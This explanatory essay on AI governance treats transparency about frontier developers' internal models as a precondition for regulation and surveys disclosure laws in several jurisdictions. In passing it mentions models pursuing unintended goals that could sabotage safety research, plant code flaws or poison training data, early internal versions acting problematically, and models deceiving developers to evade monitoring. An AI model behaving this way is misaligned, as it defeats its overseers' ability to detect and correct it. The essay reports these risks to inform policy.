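# Societal transparency as a precondition for governing advanced AI

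## What transparency means, and whose transparency is at issue

In debates about artificial intelligence, societal transparency means the transparency of the companies, laboratories and governments that build, buy and regulate AI. Some writers hold that nobody can govern powerful AI without it, because a rule means little if outsiders can't tell whether the institutions it covers comply. Critics reply that disclosures often go unread, that they can help rivals and thieves, and that some forms of transparency are hard to distinguish from spying. Much of the dispute is about how outsiders would find out if a company had trained a dangerous model and was using it only internally.

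In 2026 the public learned about a new AI model by accident. On February 24, Anthropic, an American AI company, opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to widespread use by its own staff, after a 24-hour internal review meant to rule out damage to the company's own systems. For the next thirty days, people outside Anthropic knew about the model only if Anthropic chose to tell them. Then, on March 26, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a draft announcement of the model was in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. According to the draft, the company believed that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. The details of the internal release and review come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report it published on April 7.

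An outsider that month could have looked for signs of Anthropic's model weights, compute or algorithmic secrets. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company or state project that trains the most capable models. Training runs a model over huge amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, the model weights, until it performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release their models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour, and whoever has a copy can run the model. Training also takes compute, meaning chips and the time they spend working. Compute leaves physical traces because chips fill buildings and draw electricity, but a data centre looks much the same from the road whether it is serving customers or training something new. Algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models more capable, leave hardly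 any trace because they are held in the files and memories of the staff.

Most earlier work reserves the term "internal use" for systems that only the developer can access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead counts any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining core infrastructure. Under this definition, a model that anyone can buy is also internal if it helps write the training code for its successor. This definition better reflects what outsiders cannot see, since a customer who uses the model every day still learns nothing about what it does for its developer.

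The matter is pressing because a model used inside a laboratory can do harm before it has any customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, starts from the expectation that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them. Safety tests before release, the usual safeguard, come too late to prevent harm from that use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these tests with crash tests on cars and choking tests on toys, which suit products whose main danger is to the customer. According to Charnock and colleagues, a model that pursued goals its developers did not intend, or that an attacker had compromised, could, for example, skew safety research, plant exploitable flaws in code or poison the data that trains later models.

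### Transparency and the words around it

An actor is transparent when the people who need information about it can get, check, understand and use that information. Most of this definition comes from David Heald, a specialist in public finance, who holds in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency* (2022) that effective transparency requires an audience able to access, understand and use the information. The definition also includes checking because information about AI usually comes from the company it concerns, which has a financial interest in what it discloses.

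The definition makes transparency relative to a particular person or group. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra et al., 2026) surveyed 400 users, builders and regulators of generative AI and found that the three groups meant much the same thing by the word but differed over whether they had it. Among builders, 53% thought that current practice reflected their needs very well, compared with 28% of ordinary users. The researchers recruited participants online and through acquaintances, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

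Disclosure is a narrower thing, namely whatever an actor hands over about itself, whether or not anyone can check it. Openness means that outsiders are free to look. Heald's best-known point is that an organisation can be open about its documents and procedures and still fail to be transparent, because transparency also needs somebody at the other end. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, quote his phrase for what is missing: "external receptors capable of processing the information made available". A developer might publish every log its machines produce. If no university, newspaper or ministry has the staff to read them, the public is where it was before, and possibly worse off, since a flood of material can hide the one item that matters. (How often readers do anything with what companies publish is a separate, empirical matter.)

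Openness also has a technical sense in AI. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes such models from open-source ones, because most developers who release weights withhold the training code and data. Neither kind of release reveals much about a company's internal use of AI, since the company may release one model and keep a stronger one to itself.

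Verification is an outsider's check that a statement is true or that somebody is keeping a rule, and it can take place entirely in private. Surveillance is systematic observation, usually by someone the observed cannot watch in return, and it is hard to separate from transparency. Heald recalls that Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who championed "publicity" in government, also proposed the panopticon, a prison in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking. What managers call transparency, their staff may experience as hostile surveillance. Nguyen equates the two in the title of *Transparency is Surveillance*, and takes up the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning that people who expect publication may massage the truth. Transparency and surveillance involve similar acts of looking, and differ largely in who looks, with what power, and whether the watched can look back. Proposals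 for reciprocal transparency try to secure that ability to look back.

The technical study of a model's workings is a separate matter. Interpretability research examines the representations inside a model, and explainability methods give people an intelligible reason for a particular output. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, treat both as one part of the subject and doubt that they can serve its larger goals on their own. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, show why with the example of an AI recruitment tool. A rejected candidate who asks for the reason is asking about the whole process, which includes the criteria, the other candidates and the human decisions as well as the algorithm. They call a system transparent to a person to the degree that its structure can answer that person's legitimate questions. Their account deliberately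 leaves out whether the person could understand the answer, so it covers less than Heald's, but it explains why the technical methods do not reveal internal use, since a regulator could know perfectly how one model works without knowing that a second model exists.

### Heald's directions and varieties

Heald distinguishes four directions of transparency. Transparency is upwards when superiors can see what their subordinates do, as when a regulator has the power to examine a developer's records. It is downwards when the governed can see what their governors do, as when citizens can learn what the regulator found and what it did about it. It is inwards when outsiders can see into an organisation, as when a journalist or academic can study the developer. It is outwards when insiders can see the world around them, as when a developer knows what its competitors are training.

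Heald remarks that transparency outwards attracts little public controversy. It may deserve more among AI developers, because a company's rivals can also see whatever it makes public. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one company revealed a large shift of compute towards internal work, others would feel compelled to speed up their own.

Heald also separates events from processes. Event transparency covers results, such as a hospital's outcomes or a model's test scores. Process transparency covers how an organisation works, which Heald divides into procedures and operations. British universities, for instance, publish their marking rules but keep individual students' marks private. In an AI company, the procedure would be a written policy on when to halt a project, and the operation would be the argument among staff over whether to halt a particular one. Heald wants events and procedures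 to be public but is wary of opening up operations, because people who know they are being watched perform for observers or move the real discussion out of the recorded meeting. This distinction is awkward for AI, because whether a company followed its own policy on a given day is an operational question.

The timing of disclosure also matters. Organisations can report in retrospect at fixed intervals, or in real time. Heald expects real-time reporting to be more disruptive and to provoke more window dressing, but he has annual accounts in mind, where a delay does little harm. A delay is more serious for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic's report described as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems by itself. That report came 42 days after internal use began.

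Finally, Heald contrasts effective transparency with nominal transparency, in which an organisation complies with the rules but the information never reaches an audience that can understand it. Nominal transparency can rise while effective transparency falls, and he calls the gap between them the transparency illusion. Britain, for example, scores highly on international indices of fiscal openness, yet its Treasury spent decades keeping public-private partnerships off the balance sheet. Heald treats transparency as a means to other ends. He thinks the best level probably lies somewhere between nothing and everything, and that people will dispute it on political grounds.

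### The system, the developer and the society around them

A demand for "AI transparency" may concern the AI system, its developer, or the rest of society. Transparency about the system is the most familiar kind, and covers what the system can do, how it fails and why it gave a certain answer. Transparency about the developer covers its data, staff, hardware, internal rules and unreleased models. Transparency about the rest of society concerns above all government, which buys AI, uses it and is supposed to oversee it.

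Researchers who measure transparency already distinguish the system from its developer. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of a scorecard for AI companies, reports that 33 of the original 100 indicators concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks. Another 32 concern the resources behind it, such as training data, labour practices, and the amount and ownership of the computing hardware. The rest concern downstream matters, such as distribution.

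The public may know little about a developer even when its products are household names. Aula and Erkkilä describe corporate dependencies that stretch across jurisdictions and conceal who does the work and who benefits. They also distinguish opacity caused by an organisation's secrecy from opacity caused by the public's lack of technical skill and from the opacity of machine learning itself. A company's silence about an internal model is secrecy, so advances in interpretability will not fix it.

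Government has been an object of transparency the longest. Sweden gave the public access to state documents in 1766, and freedom-of-information laws have since spread across most democracies. Heald notes that these laws don't cover private businesses. When a public body relies on a private company's AI, a citizen may therefore get no answer from either. Aula and Erkkilä point out that developers tend to treat the operational details as business secrets, which makes it hard to establish who is responsible for a mistake.

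Heald defends asking for less transparency from companies than from governments, because companies are not usually funded by taxes and competition requires some confidentiality. But he also regards published accounts as something companies owe in return for limited liability, which protects their owners' other assets, and he would ask more of firms that spend public money. Anyone who wants frontier developers to disclose more than other firms therefore needs a reason based on what they build. Transparency conflicts acutely with privacy when it applies to individuals, which is one reason to reserve the term "societal transparency" for institutions.

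### A report, an inspection and a leak

By these definitions, the Mythos system card is open and discloses a great deal, but it gives most readers rather little transparency because they have few ways to check it. Anyone can download the card, which runs to about 245 pages, and some of it is unflattering. Anthropic judged the risk from misaligned behaviour very low but higher than for its previous models, and described problematic actions by early internal versions. It also states that the model's unusually large gains came from causes other than AI speeding up AI research, but a reader would need the company's research records to test that claim. Most readers could not rerun even the ordinary tests, because Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Government organisations and other outside groups were able to check some of the report because they had tested the model. The day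 after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary of findings by one of these groups, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's own report.

A confidential inspection, by contrast, can give an inspector information that the public lacks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that METR ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and unpublished information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could release, but had no right to veto the general report that METR then published. The assessment window, February 16 to March 16, included the first weeks in which Anthropic used Mythos internally, so an inspector on these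 terms could know about a model while the public did not.

That answers the opening question for the inspector, but not for the public, which had to take METR's word. METR disclosed that any company could have withdrawn silently from the pilot before approving the release of its information, and that METR had sometimes omitted unflattering claims it thought neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Heald describes a similar split in the eurozone, where governments send some fiscal data to European institutions in confidence, so supervisors can see data that voters cannot. Those governments are required to report, however, whereas METR had access only because the companies agreed to it.

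The leak is harder to classify. Outsiders learned from the draft announcement that the model existed, which was what they most needed to know, twelve days before the official report. They could also check it, because Fortune asked one of the two security researchers who had located the material to assess it, and Anthropic confirmed that it was training and testing a new model. But outsiders can't rely on a company misconfiguring its website. The draft was also launch copy, so it contained roughly what the company already meant to say. And the leak exposed personal information, since one of the nearly 3,000 unpublished files in the same store had a title describing an employee's parental leave.

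Heald thinks that leaks which dump data into public view tend to damage effective transparency, and that the disciplined release of information serves it better. He allows that some leaks, such as the Panama Papers on offshore finance, have shifted political debate, but he calls reliance on them a symptom of unhealthy political life. The Mythos case only partly supports his view. In March 2026 there was no disciplined release for the public to rely on instead, and the leak gave it one true and important fact but no way to obtain more.

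The case for societal transparency depends on three questions. Can outsiders see enough of what developers and governments are doing, clearly and early enough to act? What would have to change in companies, regulators and the law to make that possible? Can one country make those changes alone, or must countries act together?

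## The argument that AI cannot be governed without transparency

The claim that openness must come before control is older than AI. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had seen the Anglo-American atomic bomb project from the inside during the Second World War, made it in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* in June 1950. He called openness "a primary condition for the progress and protection of civilization" (Bohr, 1950). He wanted every country to have access to information about scientific discoveries, large industrial projects and military preparations in every other. Without that access, he thought, states would race in secret to build atomic weapons, and distrust would defeat any agreement to control them.

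Much of the letter consists of Bohr's own earlier memoranda, and his position shifts between them. In July 1944 he told President Roosevelt that states would hardly accept so much openness without a guarantee of common security at the same time. By 1948 the United Nations had failed to agree on atomic energy, and Bohr was urging the United States to offer openness first because this might make an agreement possible. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory, recalled in lectures abridged in The New York Review of Books that Bohr was "quite absolute" that atomic energy could be controlled effectively only in a very open world, though Bohr did want people to keep their privacy. Roosevelt and Churchill turned him down in September 1944, mistakenly believing that he wanted to announce the bomb to the world, and asked for a close watch on him.

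### The argument in four premises

Recent writers make the same kind of claim about AI, sometimes just as strongly. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *There can be no AI regulation without corporate transparency* makes it in the title. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, disagreed about SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, but they agreed on the need for transparency. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they called democratic deliberation about AI "simply impossible" while the public, and even many experts, have no idea what companies are building. They warned that an ill-informed public might pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the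 governor commissioned in the month of his veto, describes transparency as "a fundamental prerequisite of social responsibility and accountability".

With every step made explicit, the argument runs like this:

1. To govern AI is to set suitable rules for it and to notice when somebody breaks them.
2. Both tasks require facts about how companies and governments are developing AI.
3. A few actors hold those facts, and they have reasons to conceal them.
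4. Nothing except transparency supplies the facts.

Transparency must therefore come first.

The argument depends heavily on what counts as governing. A legislature that knows almost nothing about AI can still pass a law about it. Under Premise 1, this counts as governing only if the law suits its purpose and somebody would notice a breach. That definition seems fair, although it assumes part of the conclusion.

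Bommasani and colleagues give examples of both needs in premise 2. A government that knows how developers manage risk can judge whether it needs to intervene further, and one that knows how a particular company behaves can send its few enforcement staff where they are needed. But the facts a government needs are hard to specify in advance. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's pilot assessment of AI companies, describes this problem in *Total research transparency would be nice*, a July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. METR had to show the companies that each question bore on the risk of models pursuing unintended goals, so it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. A friend of hers compared this to auditing a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the occupants whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

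Rules also differ in how much an inspector needs to know to check compliance. One measurement can show whether a training run exceeds a size limit. Checking compliance with a duty to keep risks acceptably low requires knowledge of the model, its safeguards and the people who use it.

Developers have honest reasons for secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets and preventing the theft of model weights, so Premise 3 does not imply bad faith. Outsiders cannot get round this secrecy by repeating the work, because a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Bommasani and colleagues draw a comparison with the oil industry. From the 1960s to the 1980s, energy companies modelled global warming accurately while publicly stressing how uncertain it was.

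The comparison only partly supports the argument. University scientists reached similar projections without the companies' help, because anyone can measure the air, and governments were still slow to act. Outsiders can therefore sometimes learn what a company conceals, but governments may not act on it. AI differs in that university researchers cannot study a model they don't know exists.

### What the substitutes still need

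Premise 4 is the easiest to attack, because several policies promise to control AI without much knowledge of what developers are doing.

One way to govern AI that relies less on transparency is to make companies pay for harm after it happens. Regulators then don't need to know which precautions are best, because each company knows its own system and has a financial reason to find out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability, under which people can sue for injuries, as America's default way of governing frontier AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes a case for putting liability ahead of disclosure when a company's harms fall largely on strangers who cannot see how well it manages its systems. Having to pay for harm might give such a company enough reason to take care, whereas publishing information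 will not.

That may well be right, but a claimant must still show who caused the harm and, usually, that they were careless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which concerns AI that gives legal help, adds that proof takes technical expertise and costly discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. Discovery provides some transparency, but only after the damage is done. Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness, but claimants would still have to prove cause. A court also cannot collect more than a company owns, which may be too little to cover the harm from a catastrophe.

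Outsiders can also test any model they can buy or download, without asking the developer's permission. But Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that the most capable models are often unreleased. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from two researchers that companies have often left safeguards off the models they run internally. If so, a tester who finds that the public model refuses dangerous requests learns little about the one its developer is using. To test a model before release, an outsider needs the developer's consent. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

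A rule change could make tests of public models far more informative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes also requiring the company to release the model to the public for at least 90 days first. Outsiders would then have three months to test every model before the company used it to develop a successor. But enforcing the rule would require knowing which models a company was using internally, which outsiders can't see now.

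Spies and satellites can gather information without anyone's consent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of methods of enforcing international AI agreements, concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. A site of that size needs cooling towers or chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. The cooling equipment of a site a tenth that size resembles that of a hotel or supermarket, and a site with a hundred chips fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that classifies satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

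A determined state could hide a larger data centre. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply, so a covert site might not need the public grid. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect that a data centre would be hard to find if it were underwater or otherwise well hidden, and they think satellite images work best when inspectors can visit suspicious places.

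Bohr expected the unusual industrial effort behind atomic weapons to make supervision easier, if inspectors had the right to enter facilities. AI research is harder to detect. Its only notable physical trace is chips and data centres, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), and research needs relatively few chips. To learn how the chips are being used, an intelligence agency needs an informant or an intercepted message, and it may refuse to share what it learns for fear of exposing the source.

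A government might not need to understand AI development if it banned development above a certain scale and enforced the ban by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is promising because so few companies can make the hardware. TSMC, in Taiwan, produces almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the specialised memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could cut the power if they couldn't tell what the chips there were doing.

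Chips already in circulation are harder to track. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Its catalogue of large data centres covers buildings that house only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and they cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

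A ban of this kind requires detailed knowledge of hardware, including sales records, deliveries and what is inside buildings, but little knowledge of what developers are thinking. It also requires a threshold, and the right threshold changes because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer chips. Developers know most about how fast that is happening. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed already set different limits above which training would be prohibited, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousandfold range.

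In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue for relying less on controlling developers, because they expect such control to weaken as training becomes cheaper. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. The paper therefore recommends that society prepare for harmful uses of AI as well as try to prevent dangerous models. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make such an attack harder to attempt by hiding staff contact details, and harder to complete by training staff to spot the emails. It can limit the damage from a successful attack by keeping false documents among the real ones.

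Adaptation works best against technology that has already spread, because outsiders can study it. But Bernardi and colleagues list much that society needs to know earlier. They want reports on large training runs, which indicate where new capabilities will appear, and the results of safety tests before release. After release, they want usage figures and incident reports. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* similarly argues that when a company learns its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, the experts who would have to prepare a defence need to hear of it at once. A power company could hardly have prepared for Mythos before the leak of March 2026. Adaptation also does little about harm that begins inside a laboratory, before the technology has spread.

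Premise 4 is therefore too strong. Each substitute still depends on facts that somebody else holds, but different people need different facts. A court needs internal documents after the event, an inspector needs chip records, and a hospital needs a warning, but none of them needs the public to see a developer's algorithms.

### Necessary, helpful or proportionate

The argument is harder to defend if its conclusion is read strictly, to mean that nobody can govern AI at all without transparency. Bohr held such a view about nuclear weapons, but the superpowers signed arms control treaties from the 1960s onwards without anything like the open world he thought necessary. A government could also ban large data centres without knowing anything about the models inside them, and would notice many breaches. The strict reading is more plausible for rules about what happens inside a company, such as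 a rule on which models may do AI research, because nobody can enforce those by watching the company from outside.

On a much weaker reading, transparency merely helps governance. Almost everyone would accept that, including AI companies, but it gives no reason to put transparency ahead of liability, for example, or to accept its drawbacks. Bommasani and colleagues come closer to this reading than their word "prerequisite" suggests. They also call transparency "often insufficient" unless somebody verifies what companies disclose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that disclosure can remedy secrecy but not a gap in ability so wide that overseers cannot evaluate the AI.

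The claim that the need for transparency grows with the stakes seems more defensible. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, applies this idea to states that do not trust each other. Such an agreement requires at least enough transparency for each side to verify the other's compliance. A rule that chatbots must identify themselves as machines could still work despite a fair amount of cheating, but a ban on technology that might give its owner military dominance could not.

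### How much detection is enough

A simple model of deterrence makes "enough" exact. Suppose that a company or a state is deciding whether to break a rule. Let G be what it gains, compared with complying, if it cheats and nobody finds out. If somebody does catch it, it gains nothing and loses L. With a detection probability of p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average, and complying is worth zero. Cheating stops paying when pL is greater than (1 − p)G, or in other words when

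p > G / (G + L).

If the gain is 10 and the loss is 40, the threshold is 10/50, or 20%. Inspectors could miss three cheats in every four and still deter cheating. If the gain rises to 1,000 while the loss stays at 40, the threshold becomes 1,000/1,040, or about 96%, and inspectors who miss even one cheat in twenty would not deter cheating.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to L, so a government can also lower it by raising the penalty. With a gain of 1,000, a loss of 4,000 brings the threshold back to 20%. Such a penalty is hard to impose, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a nuclear-armed state may refuse to accept any penalty. Some substitutes for transparency help by reducing G instead. A cheat with few chips gains less from a secret project, and so does an attacker whose targets have good defences. In these terms, Bohr was arguing that G was smaller than it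 looked when he warned Roosevelt that a permanent menace might outweigh any temporary advantage from the bomb.

In the model, the cheat knows the odds, cares only about average outcomes and decides once. Real decision-makers may underestimate p and cheat anyway, or fear disgrace so much that a lower p would deter them. A long project also gives inspectors several chances to find it. If they have an independent 20% chance each year, they will catch a three-year project about 49% of the time. But at that rate they would need fifteen years to reach the 96% needed to deter cheating for the larger prize.

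The timing of detection matters more than any of this. In the model, detection cancels the gain, as it might if inspectors shut down a training run halfway. If the cheater keeps the gain, perhaps because it has already trained the model and hidden a copy of the weights, then p must exceed G/L. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, that raises the threshold from 20% to 25%. With a gain of 1,000 and the same loss, G/L is 25, so even certain detection would not deter cheating.

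The model also assumes that cheats who are caught are punished. If they always forfeit the gain but suffer the penalty only half the time, the threshold is 33% for a gain of 10 and a loss of 40. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after inspectors find a violation, and for the largest prizes that question may be as hard to solve as detection.

A high p does not require publicity, since one inspector with full access might be enough. The model also takes the rule as given, so it cannot show how much lawmakers need to know to choose a good one.

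### Whether transparency must precede rules

If lawmakers need facts before they can write rules, and companies release facts only when rules compel them, the first rule can be a requirement to disclose information. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* defends disclosure requirements partly because they would help policymakers decide whether further regulation is warranted. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, similarly expect reports from developers to help policymakers design better-targeted rules. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a summary of points on which AI researchers agree, calls for governments to set up such reporting. American pesticide regulation, one of Bommasani and colleagues' examples, has long worked this way. Agencies evaluate pesticides through toxicity studies and re-evaluate them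 as the science changes.

The alternative is to rely on companies to disclose information voluntarily, and they have proved unreliable. Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. Transformer reports that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published any safety results, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. The same article calls transparency the only viable check on AI companies in the absence of binding regulation, but without such regulation the companies decide how much to disclose.

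A disclosure rule only partly escapes the problem, because the people who write it have to know what to ask. Like any other rule, it can also be broken, and a company with a lot to hide may gain by breaking it. One reader of the Transformer article wondered whether mandatory disclosure would drive models underground. Under the deterrence model it could, unless someone had a good chance of noticing what a company left out. Some of the first checks would therefore have to come from sources the company doesn't control, such as chip records and informants.

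Legislators might also pass a disclosure law and stop there. Some scholars call this "transparency washing", the pursuit of transparency instead of real change. Bommasani and colleagues reply that governments should plan in advance how they will analyse the information and act on it. Waiting for complete information is also risky. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective policies, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. If every other rule had to wait for full transparency, a company that disliked regulation could postpone it by disclosing slowly. In 1944, Bohr thought that states would accept openness only together with a guarantee of security. That view fits this situation better than his later hope that openness could come first.

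## What AI developers disclose now

At the end of 2026, the largest AI developers publish a good deal about the models they sell, tell regulators somewhat more in confidence, and reveal very little about the models they use only internally. Laws in California, the European Union and China already require some of this disclosure. New York and Illinois will add requirements on January 1, 2027.

### The American state laws

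The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those whose revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of the ways the law lists, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

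When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A smaller frontier developer has to publish little more than the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. This rewards vagueness, because a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, and a loosely worded framework is hard to violate.

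The state government receives some information that the public does not. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if somebody is in imminent danger. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company whose best model is stolen owes the state no report under this law until somebody is hurt or killed. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which the developer is the first to judge.

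Companies and members of the public file incident reports through Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, where the office promises confidentiality. SB 53 also exempts the reports from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES must send legislators an annual summary of incidents, without names.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" class. If hiding an incident were worth $10 million to a company, the simple deterrence model above implies that the state would need about a 91% chance of discovering it to deter the company. Yet no one is required to check what the companies publish. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits, according to the same Assembly committee,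 but the legislature removed that requirement. SB 53 cites with approval a report by Bommasani and colleagues that recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

New York began with a different bill, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains the final text of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours after a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers. They must also file a statement every two years identifying their main owners. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act requires no audits, but it lets the new office make rules and consider further reporting requirements. That power could matter more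 than the fines, because the office can change its questions as it learns, whereas California's legislature would have to pass another law.

Illinois will be the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin only in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary. Each large developer must then hire an auditor every year. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditor will see unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company may impose security and confidentiality rules. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, forbids any payment that depends on the audit's result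 and gives the company 30 days to publish a redacted report. It also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rest of the law as largely similar to the other two laws, with enforcement by the Attorney General.

The Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a company has a framework of the required kind and follows it. A company that followed a weak framework could pass the audit.

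### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act gives the regulator more power to obtain information itself. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The company must also keep technical documentation, which the European Commission's AI Office can demand. Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when more than 10²⁵ operations are used in training, a tenth of the American threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that they will. They must also test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

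In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that spells out the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies that sign it can rely on it to show that they comply. They send the AI Office a safety framework and, by the time they release a model, a report on its risks. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. Companies have five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of a model's weights, so European officials should hear of some thefts that California's would not. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still binds it.

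The Act allowed the Commission to fine these developers from August 2, 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also require access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint experts to do so. None of the three American laws gives a state regulator that power.

The European public will see much less than regulators. Signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where publication would help reduce the risks. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations, says that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information into private channels.

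China's rules mainly govern what AI products say to the public. Under regulations from 2022 and 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The 2022 rules allow the company to file the algorithm details up to ten working days after launch, but in practice it needs approval before opening a generative service to the public. Companies that build products on an approved model go through a lighter registration with provincial officials. Officials test the models and can require a company to explain its training data and methods. They can also suspend a service, a far heavier threat than the fines in the 2022 rules, which reach only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000). The regulator publishes lists of approved services, so the public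 can see that a chatbot passed, but not how well it did or what officials asked it.

### What companies publish in practice

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, academic researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them, giving one point for each of 100 items a company adequately disclosed. The items range from the water used in training to the number of people who use the company's products. Seven companies reported on themselves. The researchers gathered information on the other six with help from AI search agents, whose findings they checked by hand.

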